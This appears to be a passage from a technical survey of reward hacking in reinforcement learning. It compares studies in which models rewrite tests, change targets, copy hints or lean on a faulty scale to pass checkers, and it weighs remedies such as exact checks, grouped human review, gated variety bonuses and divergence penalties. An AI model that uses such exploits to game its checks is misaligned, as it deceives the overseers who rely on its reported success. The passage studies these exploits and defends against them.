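Li and colleagues propose that the studies disagree because their exploits differ in how widely they work. Each wrong program in Zhang's study passes on a particular problem, while rewriting the test in Countdown-Code works on every problem. They call this a hypothesis because nobody has measured the weighted fraction in their formula for either study, but the published results allow a rough test.

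| Study | Exploit | Where it works | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khalifa and colleagues | Rewriting the test or the problem | Every problem | Above 96% in two models, near zero in another |
| Helff and colleagues | Listing the trains by name | Every puzzle | Grew |
| Moya and colleagues | Copying the hint | Every prompt | From about half of accepted answers to 98% |
| Egashira and colleagues | Including a particular phrase | Every sum | Grew or faded, depending on the phrase |
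| Zhang | Particular wrong programs | Mostly one problem each | Stayed about the same |

The broad pattern fits, since every large increase involved an exploit that worked everywhere. But three results don't fit well.

Zhang's wrong programs mostly persisted, although they should have declined as the narrow exploits did in the multiplication task. A KL penalty can't have preserved them, because Zhang used none. One possible reason is that training often had no correct solution to strengthen instead. On problems where every passing program that Zhang had sampled before training was wrong, only 14.9 per cent of the groups with mixed rewards contained a correct solution.

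Llama 3.1 8B's result is also hard to explain. Its exploit was as universal as that of the models that exceeded 96 per cent, since they all faced the same problems and the same checker. Universality therefore can't account for the difference, although the models may have differed in how often they tried the exploit.

The phrases that Egashira and colleagues tested are harder to reconcile with the formula. The checker accepted each phrase on every sum, so on a simple reading of the formula, all of them should have spread. Instead, phrases that were uncommon at the start and tended to accompany worse answers became rarer. Perhaps training discouraged similar wording that lacked the exact phrase, and the phrase declined with it. The formula omits the part of the dynamics that would include this effect.

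The studies also differ in how reliably the exploits passed and how common they were at the start, and these differences could explain much of the pattern without universality. Rewriting a test and copying a hint are both easier than solving the problem, so these exploits passed more reliably than honest work did. Zhang's wrong programs had no such advantage, because they were failed attempts at honest work. Starting frequencies ranged from half of the accepted answers for the copied hint to almost none in the Countdown models.

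The multiplication task separates these factors better, because a wrong answer always passes where the checker accepts it and the starting share was about the same in every condition. It provides good evidence that universality matters, but not that universality explains the results in language models. In a cleaner experiment on Countdown-Code, researchers could accept rewritten tests on a chosen fraction of problems and reject them on the rest, keeping the starting model the same. If the exploit spread at a high fraction and declined at a low one, the hypothesis would have much stronger support.

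### Rare legitimate solutions face the same pressure

The mathematics behind these results depends only on what the checker accepts, not on whether a solution is correct, so it applies to unusual correct solutions as well as to exploits.

Rad and colleagues found that competition among correct solutions has a single winner. In their model of GRPO, the correct solution that was most common at the start eventually takes all the probability, even when the checker makes no errors. Li and colleagues give a formula for a similar effect within one problem. For two accepted answers with probabilities π₁ and π₂, ordinary gradient training without shared parameters or a KL penalty changes ln(π₁/π₂) at a rate proportional to

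(π₁ − π₂)(1 − V).

In the four-strategy example, the common solution has a probability of 0.60, the rare good solution 0.04 and the exploit 0.01, and the pass rate is 0.65. The common solution initially gains on the exploit at a rate of 0.59 × 0.35, or about 0.21, and on the rare good solution at 0.56 × 0.35, or about 0.20. Training therefore displaces the rare good solution almost as fast as it displaces the exploit.

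Because the model uses the same parameters for every problem, a legitimate method that solves only a few problems can become less likely to be used when the model tries it on others and fails. The same happens to a narrow exploit, but not to one that fools the checker on every problem. With ordinary rewards, a broad exploit may therefore be more likely to survive than a specialised but legitimate strategy. Neither experiment measured how many good alternatives were lost while the exploits spread, because the multiplication problems have only one right answer each and Khalifa and colleagues did not distinguish between honest ways of solving a Countdown problem.

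## Removing exploits while keeping legitimate alternatives

Deleting rare strategies would be a poor remedy, because ordinary training can lose a specialised good strategy while keeping an exploit that works everywhere. A designer can instead act before an attempt enters the accepted set, after a program has sorted the set into groups, when training gives a bonus for variety, or in the training objective itself. At each point, a remedy that stops an exploit may also stop an unusual good solution.

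### Independent checks at admission

The o4-mini examples from which other models learned to cheat at Countdown had been filtered using the same test that the exploits fooled. The control run excluded exploits by using an exact check against the original numbers and target. Khalifa and colleagues found that the model then solved more problems honestly than under any other remedy they tried. The exact check runs only once, on a fixed set of examples, whereas a corrected reward would need it for every attempt in training.

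This check doesn't penalise unusual solutions, since any valid expression passes. Few tasks have such a check, but partial checks can help. Khalifa and colleagues recommend making the test file read-only and comparing the files before and after each attempt. A read-only test would stop the model that rewrote the test but not the one that changed the target, because the target is in the same file as the answer. Comparing the files catches both, since a wrong answer in this environment can pass only if the model edits the test, the numbers or the target.

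*Intrinsic Robot Rewarding* (Schaffer, Elkhayat and colleagues, 2026) proposes scoring a robot's final camera image by its distance from the final images of successful demonstrations. The method keeps each of these images as a separate reference, so several acceptable positions of an object can count as success. An independent safety system can also abort an attempt, which sets its reward to zero.

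Schaffer and colleagues have not tested the reward or the abort. They tested only the policy they hope to improve, which learned from 245 demonstrations and put a small cube into a container in 28 of 50 attempts. Two of the 22 failures involved an emergency stop or an arm position that the robot could not move out of normally. Those attempts failed anyway, so they don't show whether an abort would catch attempts that wrongly pass.

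In principle, an abort suits this problem well because it depends on what the robot did, not on how many other attempts did the same. A rare but safe strategy therefore keeps its full reward. A limit on mechanical stress would have denied the reward to the tokamak controller that strained the machine, which is roughly what the physicists wanted. But an abort would not catch a robot that leans gently on a basket, because that breaks no safety limit.

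The distance score is less favourable to rare strategies. It averages the squared distance to the k nearest references, and the designer chooses k. In the earlier example with six successes at 0 and two at 10, suppose k = 3. A new attempt that ends at 0 has an average of 0, but one that ends at 10 has an average of (0 + 0 + 100)/3, or about 33, because its third-nearest reference belongs to the other strategy. Setting k to 1 or 2 avoids this. The pass threshold carries a similar risk. Schaffer and colleagues aim to accept at least 90 per cent of real successes, but a threshold could meet that target while rejecting every example of a strategy that makes up 4 per cent of those successes.

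### Forbidding known exploits

In the cleaning grid, Osei subtracted 2 from the training reward each time the robot covered a patch of dirt, and 2 more if it was still carrying dirt at the end. Without these penalties, the trained robot covered two of the four patches and delivered none. With them, the robot covered none and delivered two. Both robots had a sensor score of 23.

Two of the second robot's three sensor points came from deliveries, but it still gained the third through an exploit, by picking up a patch and never delivering it. Besides the penalty, the second robot trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of every training batch came from demonstrations of honest delivery. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote those demonstrations, and deliveries fell back towards the level without the penalty. The demonstrations were essential, so the comparison can't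 show how much the penalty would achieve alone. Osei used one fixed layout for all the training and testing.

A limit on the total cost would give a firmer guarantee. The sensor's gain equals deliveries plus cost, so if Osei's program stops a robot once its cost reaches K, the robot must have delivered at least its sensor gain minus K. Osei proves this but did not train a robot under such a limit.

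A list of forbidden actions leaves every unlisted route open, so it preserves unusual ways of reaching the bin. It can still penalise legitimate behaviour, because a robot that runs out of time on its way to the bin receives the same penalty as one that never tried to deliver. Designers can also list only the exploits they already know about. Laidlaw and colleagues object that such constraints move the difficulty from writing a reward to writing the constraints.

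### Filtering demonstrations by results

A filter can also use the robot's own results to decide which demonstrations to keep. *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (Chen, Lessing and colleagues, 2025) addresses demonstrations that succeed for a person but are hard for a robot to copy. For example, a person can pick up a spoon by the edge of its bowl, but a spoon held that way tends to slip out of a gripper. The paper's method, Demo-SCORE, has four steps.

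1. Train a policy on all the demonstrations.
2. Let versions of the policy from several stages of training attempt the task, and record which attempts succeed.
3. Train a small classifier to predict success from the positions of the robot's joints and gripper, and check it on attempts by the final version.
4. Average the predictions over each demonstration, discard those that score below the average for the robot's own attempts, and train a new policy on the rest.

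Fewer than 100 attempts can be enough for this. In simulated and real tasks, the new policy succeeded 15 to 35 percentage points more often than a policy trained on everything.

The filter would probably do the opposite of what the designer wants if it were applied to the basket with its faulty scale. Suppose the demonstrations contain 60 soup-first runs, 30 cream-cheese-first runs and 10 leaning runs, and the robot reproduces them in these proportions. Suppose also that it passes 90 per cent of the time with soup first, 60 per cent with cream cheese first, for which it has fewer examples to learn from, and always with leaning. Its average pass rate is then 82 per cent. If the classifier predicts these rates accurately, the filter keeps the soup-first and leaning runs and discards every cream-cheese-first run, even though that strategy is a good one. The exploit's share of the runs rises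 from 10 to 14 per cent.

Chen and colleagues assume that all the demonstrations are real successes, and they do not claim to remove exploits. They list underrepresented strategies among those that can hurt performance, which makes sense if the aim is the highest success rate. Someone who wants to keep a rare alternative would have to collect more examples of it before applying the filter.

### Looking at every group

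Any check that people write in advance may miss an exploit they haven't thought of. A person can watch recordings instead, but training produces too many to watch, so the choice of sample matters. Keeping successes in separate groups improves safety most by helping with this choice.

Suppose that 100 accepted attempts at the basket task include 60 soup-first runs, 30 cream-cheese-first runs, seven runs that use a rare good method, such as carrying both items at once, and three runs that lean on the rim. A reviewer has time for ten recordings. If the reviewer picks them at random, the probability that none of them shows leaning is

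(90 × 89 × 88)/(100 × 99 × 98) ≈ 0.73.

The reviewer therefore misses the exploit 73 per cent of the time, and would need to watch 63 recordings for a 95 per cent chance of finding it. If a program has grouped the recordings by the four behaviours, the reviewer can watch three from each of the two large groups and two from each of the two small ones, and those ten recordings are certain to include leaning.

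Grouping also ensures that the reviewer sees the rare good method and can approve it explicitly. A random sample of ten misses that method 47 per cent of the time.

The amount of work in this review depends on the number of groups, not the number of attempts. If an exploit accounts for one in 1,000 attempts in a very large accepted set, ten recordings chosen at random will miss it 99 per cent of the time. A few recordings from each group will include it if it forms its own group.

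That condition can easily fail. Suppose the program groups the three leaning runs with the soup-first runs, making a group of 63. A reviewer who watches four recordings from that group and three from each of the other two has an 82 per cent chance of missing the exploit, which is worse than with random sampling. DBSCAN, the clustering program in SRPO, might also label the three runs as noise, so the reviewer needs to look at the runs that belong to no group.

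In Countdown-Code, whether grouping answers separates exploits from honest solutions can depend on how they are grouped. A program that grouped answers by which file they changed would separate the answers that rewrote the tests. If it grouped them by their text, it might put exploits that changed only the target with the honest solutions, because they differ by only a number or two.

The reviewer also has to recognise the exploit. If a reviewer spots leaning in 70 per cent of recordings and makes independent mistakes, two recordings give a 91 per cent chance of spotting it at least once. The mistakes are unlikely to be independent, though. The people who judged the simulated robot hand, for example, all saw it from the same misleading angle. Wrongly rejecting a legitimate strategy does more damage here than in a review of single attempts, because one decision removes the whole strategy.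 A reviewer who had rejected AlphaGo's fifth-line move as absurd would have rejected every game that used it. A second opinion, or a test with different evidence, therefore seems sensible before rejecting a group.

This argument supports sorting successes into groups for review. A designer can do this whatever reward the robot trains on, and it doesn't require giving partial reward for resembling each group. The reward also has to reflect what the designer decides about each group. Removing the three leaning runs from SRPO's reference would stop failed attempts from earning credit for resembling them. But every new leaning run would still pass the scale and earn 1 unless someone also marked such runs as failures.

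### Gates on bonuses for variety

Methods that give a bonus for unusual answers are open to exploits, because nonsense is also unusual. Their designers therefore add a gate, a condition that an answer must meet to receive the bonus.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, give the bonus only to answers that the checker marks as correct. Their method, DIVER, trains language models on mathematics problems. It measures variety either by how little an answer's wording overlaps with that of other answers to the same problem, or by the fraction of its equations that no other answer contains. The reward is

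1 + λd for an accepted answer, and 0 for a rejected one,

where d is the measure of variety and λ sets the size of the bonus. The program also caps the bonus and reduces λ during training.

Without the gate, when all answers or only wrong ones could earn the bonus, test accuracy fell sharply and the answers became very long, because length was an easy way to be different. A length penalty stopped the answers growing, but accuracy remained poor. With the gate, the version of DIVER that used both measures averaged 43.1 per cent on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 40.7 for a version of GRPO modified to explore more and 41.8 for the best competing exploration method. On questions outside mathematics, it averaged 58.8 per cent, compared with 55.2 for the modified GRPO.

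These gains show that the gate excludes answers the checker rejects, but it doesn't exclude exploits the checker accepts. Suppose the checker accepts six answers. Five are valid and use mostly the same equations, so d = 0.2 for each. The sixth reaches the right number through unrelated and invalid equations, so d = 1. With λ = 0.1, the valid answers receive 1.02 and the exploit receives 1.10, the same as a valid answer by a rare method would. In general, the difference in reward between two accepted answers is λ times their difference in variety, because both receive the same reward from the checker.

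A theorem in the paper is meant to guarantee that the bonus leaves the best policies unchanged. But the total bonus for a finished answer is proportional to its variety, so two accepted answers that used to earn the same reward no longer do, and no such guarantee can cover the choice between them. With a weak KL penalty, or none, as in DIVER, even a slightly higher reward can let one answer displace the other.

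*Forty Shades of Blue* combines variety with a less definite standard of quality. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) introduced a method called MoDA, in which a language model answers each prompt six times, under instructions that differ only in a number ("You are role 1", and so on). An answer earns a bonus for its distance from the most similar of the other five, but only if a reward model scores it above a threshold. To set the threshold, the program scores five answers from the original model and computes

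threshold = lowest score + α × (highest score − average score),

where α sets how strict the gate is. If the lowest, average and highest scores are 2, 5 and 7, and α is 0.5, the threshold is 3, so an answer can earn the bonus while scoring well below the original model's average.

Trained this way, Qwen3-8B named 40 different shades of blue in 100 attempts, compared with 18 before. With its extended reasoning switched off, its average accuracy on seven general benchmarks rose from 62.9 to 73.2 per cent. Rewarding variety alone increased variety further but produced the lowest accuracy of all the versions, and accuracy collapsed when the prompts included the numbered roles. Adding quality and variety together without a gate also lowered accuracy once variety had a large weight.

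The same reward model supplies both the quality score and the gate, so an answer that exploits its errors gets the quality reward and also becomes eligible for the bonus. This seems to have happened in some cases. Without a separate penalty for mixing languages, the model exploited the reward by mixing them, and quality fell. The gate alone didn't prevent this, so the designers wrote a rule against it, along with rules against excessive length and faulty formatting.

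In some results, it is also unclear which alternatives are legitimate. When asked for a well-received book that often appears in lists of top books, the original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* six times. The trained model named six different books, including *The Great Gatsby* but also *The Night Fire* and *The Night Tiger*, which fit the request less obviously. With extended reasoning on, variety more than doubled on a benchmark of creative prompts, but the benchmark's quality score fell from 4.90 to 3.39.

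### Using disagreement between reward models

An additional reward model can help if it makes different mistakes. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) trained image generators on a proxy reward, such as how accurately the image rendered requested text. Two other reward models, for visual appeal and for fit to human preferences, also ranked each batch of images. Each image's suspicion score was the share of the batch it beat on the proxy minus the average share it beat on the other two. An image that beat 95 per cent of the batch on the proxy but only 30 and 20 per cent on the others would score 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70. *GARDO* applied a KL penalty towards the reference policy only to the most suspicious images, about a tenth of the total.

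GARDO rewards variety separately. It multiplies an image's advantage by the image's distance from its nearest neighbour, but only if the advantage is positive, so a low-scoring image can't benefit from being unusual. However, the proxy alone determines whether the advantage is positive. An exploit with a positive advantage would therefore be reinforced more strongly if it looked unusual, and only the separate KL penalty could restrain it.

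| Training on text in images | Text accuracy | Separate quality score | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.58 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| GRPO without a KL penalty | 0.93 | 8.11 | 18.15 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty on every image | 0.86 | 9.89 | 21.32 |
| GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 21.60 |

GARDO kept nearly all the gain in text accuracy without the loss of quality. The quality score in the table comes from a model not used in training, so it is better evidence than the scores from the two models used to compute the suspicion score. On a second task, which required images with specified arrangements of objects, GARDO matched the unpenalised method's accuracy of 0.95. Its quality score was 9.27, well above the unpenalised method's 6.73 but below the starting model's. Multiplying by distance raised variety from 19.98 to 24.95.

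He and colleagues also give an example of a rare good solution. In a small simulation with several high-reward clusters, the starting model gave one cluster a tenth of the probability density of the others. An ordinary KL penalty either held training back or, when weak, let it collapse onto a few clusters, while GARDO found every cluster. However, none of the clusters was an exploit. A method that recovers every high-reward cluster would presumably recover an exploit too, unless the other reward models gave it a lower score.

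Those models determine which images are treated as suspicious, so the penalty also applies to original images that they undervalue. He and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on having suitable models. GARDO also periodically replaces the reference policy with the current policy so that the penalty doesn't hold back progress. This creates another risk, because if an exploit has already spread by then, the new reference includes it and the penalty would help preserve it.

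### Staying close to trusted behaviour

When no second checker is available, a designer can rely on the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that improving the proxy while staying close enough to that policy must also improve the true reward. Let x and y be the proxy and true rewards, each measured in standard deviations from its average under the reference policy, and let r be their correlation there. Then

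x = r y + √(1 − r²) z,

where z is the part of the proxy that is uncorrelated with the true reward. A new policy can raise the average of x by raising y, which is what the designer wants, or by raising z, which is worthless. But it can't raise the average of z by more than √χ². Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence, the sum over outcomes of (new probability)²/(old probability), minus 1. Rearranging gives

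gain in y ≥ [gain in x − √(1 − r²) √χ²] / r.

Everything on the right except r can be estimated without the true reward. Laidlaw explained in his talk that the first term alone could lead to reward hacking, and that the second keeps the policy within the range of behaviour where the proxy was a good guide.

The four-strategy example shows how this treats rare solutions. The reference policy uses the common good solution 60 per cent of the time, the rare one 4 per cent and the exploit 1 per cent. The value of r is about 0.98. The table converts the gains back into units of true reward.

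| New policy | χ² | Guaranteed change in true reward | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three, in their original proportions | 0.54 | +0.29 | +0.34 |
| Always the common solution | 0.67 | +0.28 | +0.36 |
| Always the rare good solution | 24 | −0.14 | +0.36 |
| Always the exploit | 99 | −0.65 | −0.64 |

The bound correctly gives a weaker guarantee for policies that favour the exploit, but it also does so for policies that favour the rare good solution, which is as good as the common one. Among policies that always pass, the one with the best guarantee keeps the original proportions, with the exploit at 1.5 per cent of accepted attempts. Like the KL penalty, this method keeps rare exploits and rare alternatives rare without removing either.

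Chi-squared divergence discourages a move to the rarest behaviour much more sharply than KL divergence does. Moving entirely to the exploit gives a KL divergence of 4.6, and moving entirely to the rare solution gives 3.2, a ratio of 1.4. The corresponding chi-squared values have a ratio of 4.1.

Laidlaw and colleagues also change the penalty to compare occupancy measures, which record how often a policy reaches each situation and what it does there. The usual penalty in language-model training compares the probabilities of actions in each situation. Suppose a robot turns once towards the basket's rim and afterwards acts just as the reference policy would in the same position. The action penalty applies only to that one turn, but the occupancy penalty also covers the rest of the attempt, because the robot spends it in positions the reference policy hardly ever reached.

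The experiments covered traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and a language model. Occupancy penalties led to higher true reward in all the environments, while action penalties were hard to tune in some. Results with chi-squared penalties also tended to depend less on the exact penalty strength than results with KL penalties. These findings support using the method against exploits that lie outside the trusted behaviour. If the reference policy already uses an exploit often, staying close to that policy preserves the exploit.

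### Instructions and penalties during training

Khalifa and colleagues tried several remedies on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the Countdown model that had cheated most. One was inoculation prompting, which means instructing the model during training to exploit the test, then leaving that instruction out when the model is used. This is meant to teach the model to cheat only when told to.

| Remedy | Exploit rate | Honest solutions |
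|---|---|---|
| Strict instruction not to change the test | Below 20% | Fell to zero |
| Milder instruction | Below 20% | Levelled off near 40% |
| Inoculation prompting | Below 20% | Fell early, then partly recovered |
| Penalty for each exploit | Below 20% | Recovered and kept improving |
| Exploits removed before imitation | Near zero | About 78% |

The strict instruction quickly reduced cheating but destroyed the ability it was meant to protect, a loss that the exploit rate alone would not show.

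The penalties reduced an exploit's reward from 1 to 0.75, 0.50 or 0.25. The largest penalty may have worked best because it makes honest work more rewarding earlier in training. Under the smallest penalty, cheating earns more on average until the model can solve three quarters of the problems honestly, and even a model that solves 78 per cent earns only 0.78 on average, barely more than an exploit. Under the largest penalty, honest work earns more once it succeeds more than a quarter of the time.

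The benefit also carried over to other tasks. As the penalty increased, the exploit share on the HumanEval programming problems fell from 38 to 15 per cent, and on a set of harder problems from 14 to 3 per cent. The penalty applies only to answers that are wrong for the original problem, so an unusual valid expression keeps its full reward. In this environment, a simple file comparison is enough to find the exploits. Elsewhere, the penalty would be only as accurate as its detector, and it would also apply to good alternatives if the detector flagged every unusual answer.

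### Which checker errors to fix first

Designers seldom have time to fix every error in a checker. Li and colleagues used their multiplication task to compare two patches. They trained a model to give two kinds of wrong answer that the checker accepted. One was the same string on every problem, and the other was a different string for each problem. One patch made the checker reject the shared string, and the other made it reject all the individual ones. Each patch removed one accepted error per problem, so an ordinary audit would rate them equally.

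After further training, accuracy was 98.7 per cent with the first patch and 90.9 per cent with the second, a gap of 8 percentage points. At a learning rate three times as high, where training amplifies the shared error, the average gap was 38 points, and the first patch did better in nine of ten runs. The proxy reward stayed at 0.973 or above in all four conditions, so it would not have shown which patch was better.

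The reason for the gap depends on the learning rate. At the higher rate, a version of the model with separate parameters for each problem had a gap of 6 points, so the other 32 points or so require shared parameters. At the lower rate, sharing parameters added only about 2 points, and the margin of error included zero. The large gap at the higher rate is therefore good evidence for fixing shared errors first, but mainly when the learning rate is high enough to amplify them. The 95 per cent interval for that gap is also wide, from 22 to 55 points.

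Fixing a specific error preserves more variety than a general penalty does, because it changes the reward only for wrong answers. The experiment couldn't test this, since each multiplication has only one right answer. For a real checker, the finding suggests grouping accepted answers across many problems, because a shared exploit can look rare within each one.

### Removing one feature from the reward

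Padding and flattery come in degrees and may never form a distinct group of answers that a reviewer can reject. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that removes features of a language model's reward instead of whole answers. The method compares answers from before and after training with human feedback, and fits a new reward function that explains the change. A second network then splits that reward into many contributions, which people can interpret by looking at the answers in which each is largest.

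To find the features behind an exploit, the method needs a small set of known exploits. For each feature, it computes

(average contribution in the exploits − average contribution overall) / standard deviation overall,

and flags the feature if the result exceeds 2 and the feature adds to the reward in the exploits. Suppose a feature that responds to length normally contributes 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and contributes 0.5 in the exploits. Its score is 3, so the method flags it. A feature for helpfulness that rises from 1.0 to 1.2, with a standard deviation of 0.3, scores 0.67 and stays. The designer can then retrain the model without the flagged features, subtract them from the reward, or limit their total contribution. A fourth option trains the model on those of its own answers that scored well for legitimate reasons.

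Beigi and colleagues tested the method on excessive length, over-cautious refusals and an artificial case of over-optimisation. They report that it identified the features responsible with more than 90 per cent precision, and that the repaired models' other abilities stayed within 3 per cent of their original level. An honest answer loses only the part of its reward that came from a flagged feature. This is milder than rejecting the answer, but it still disadvantages people who want long answers for good reasons, because the feature detects length whether or not it is useful.
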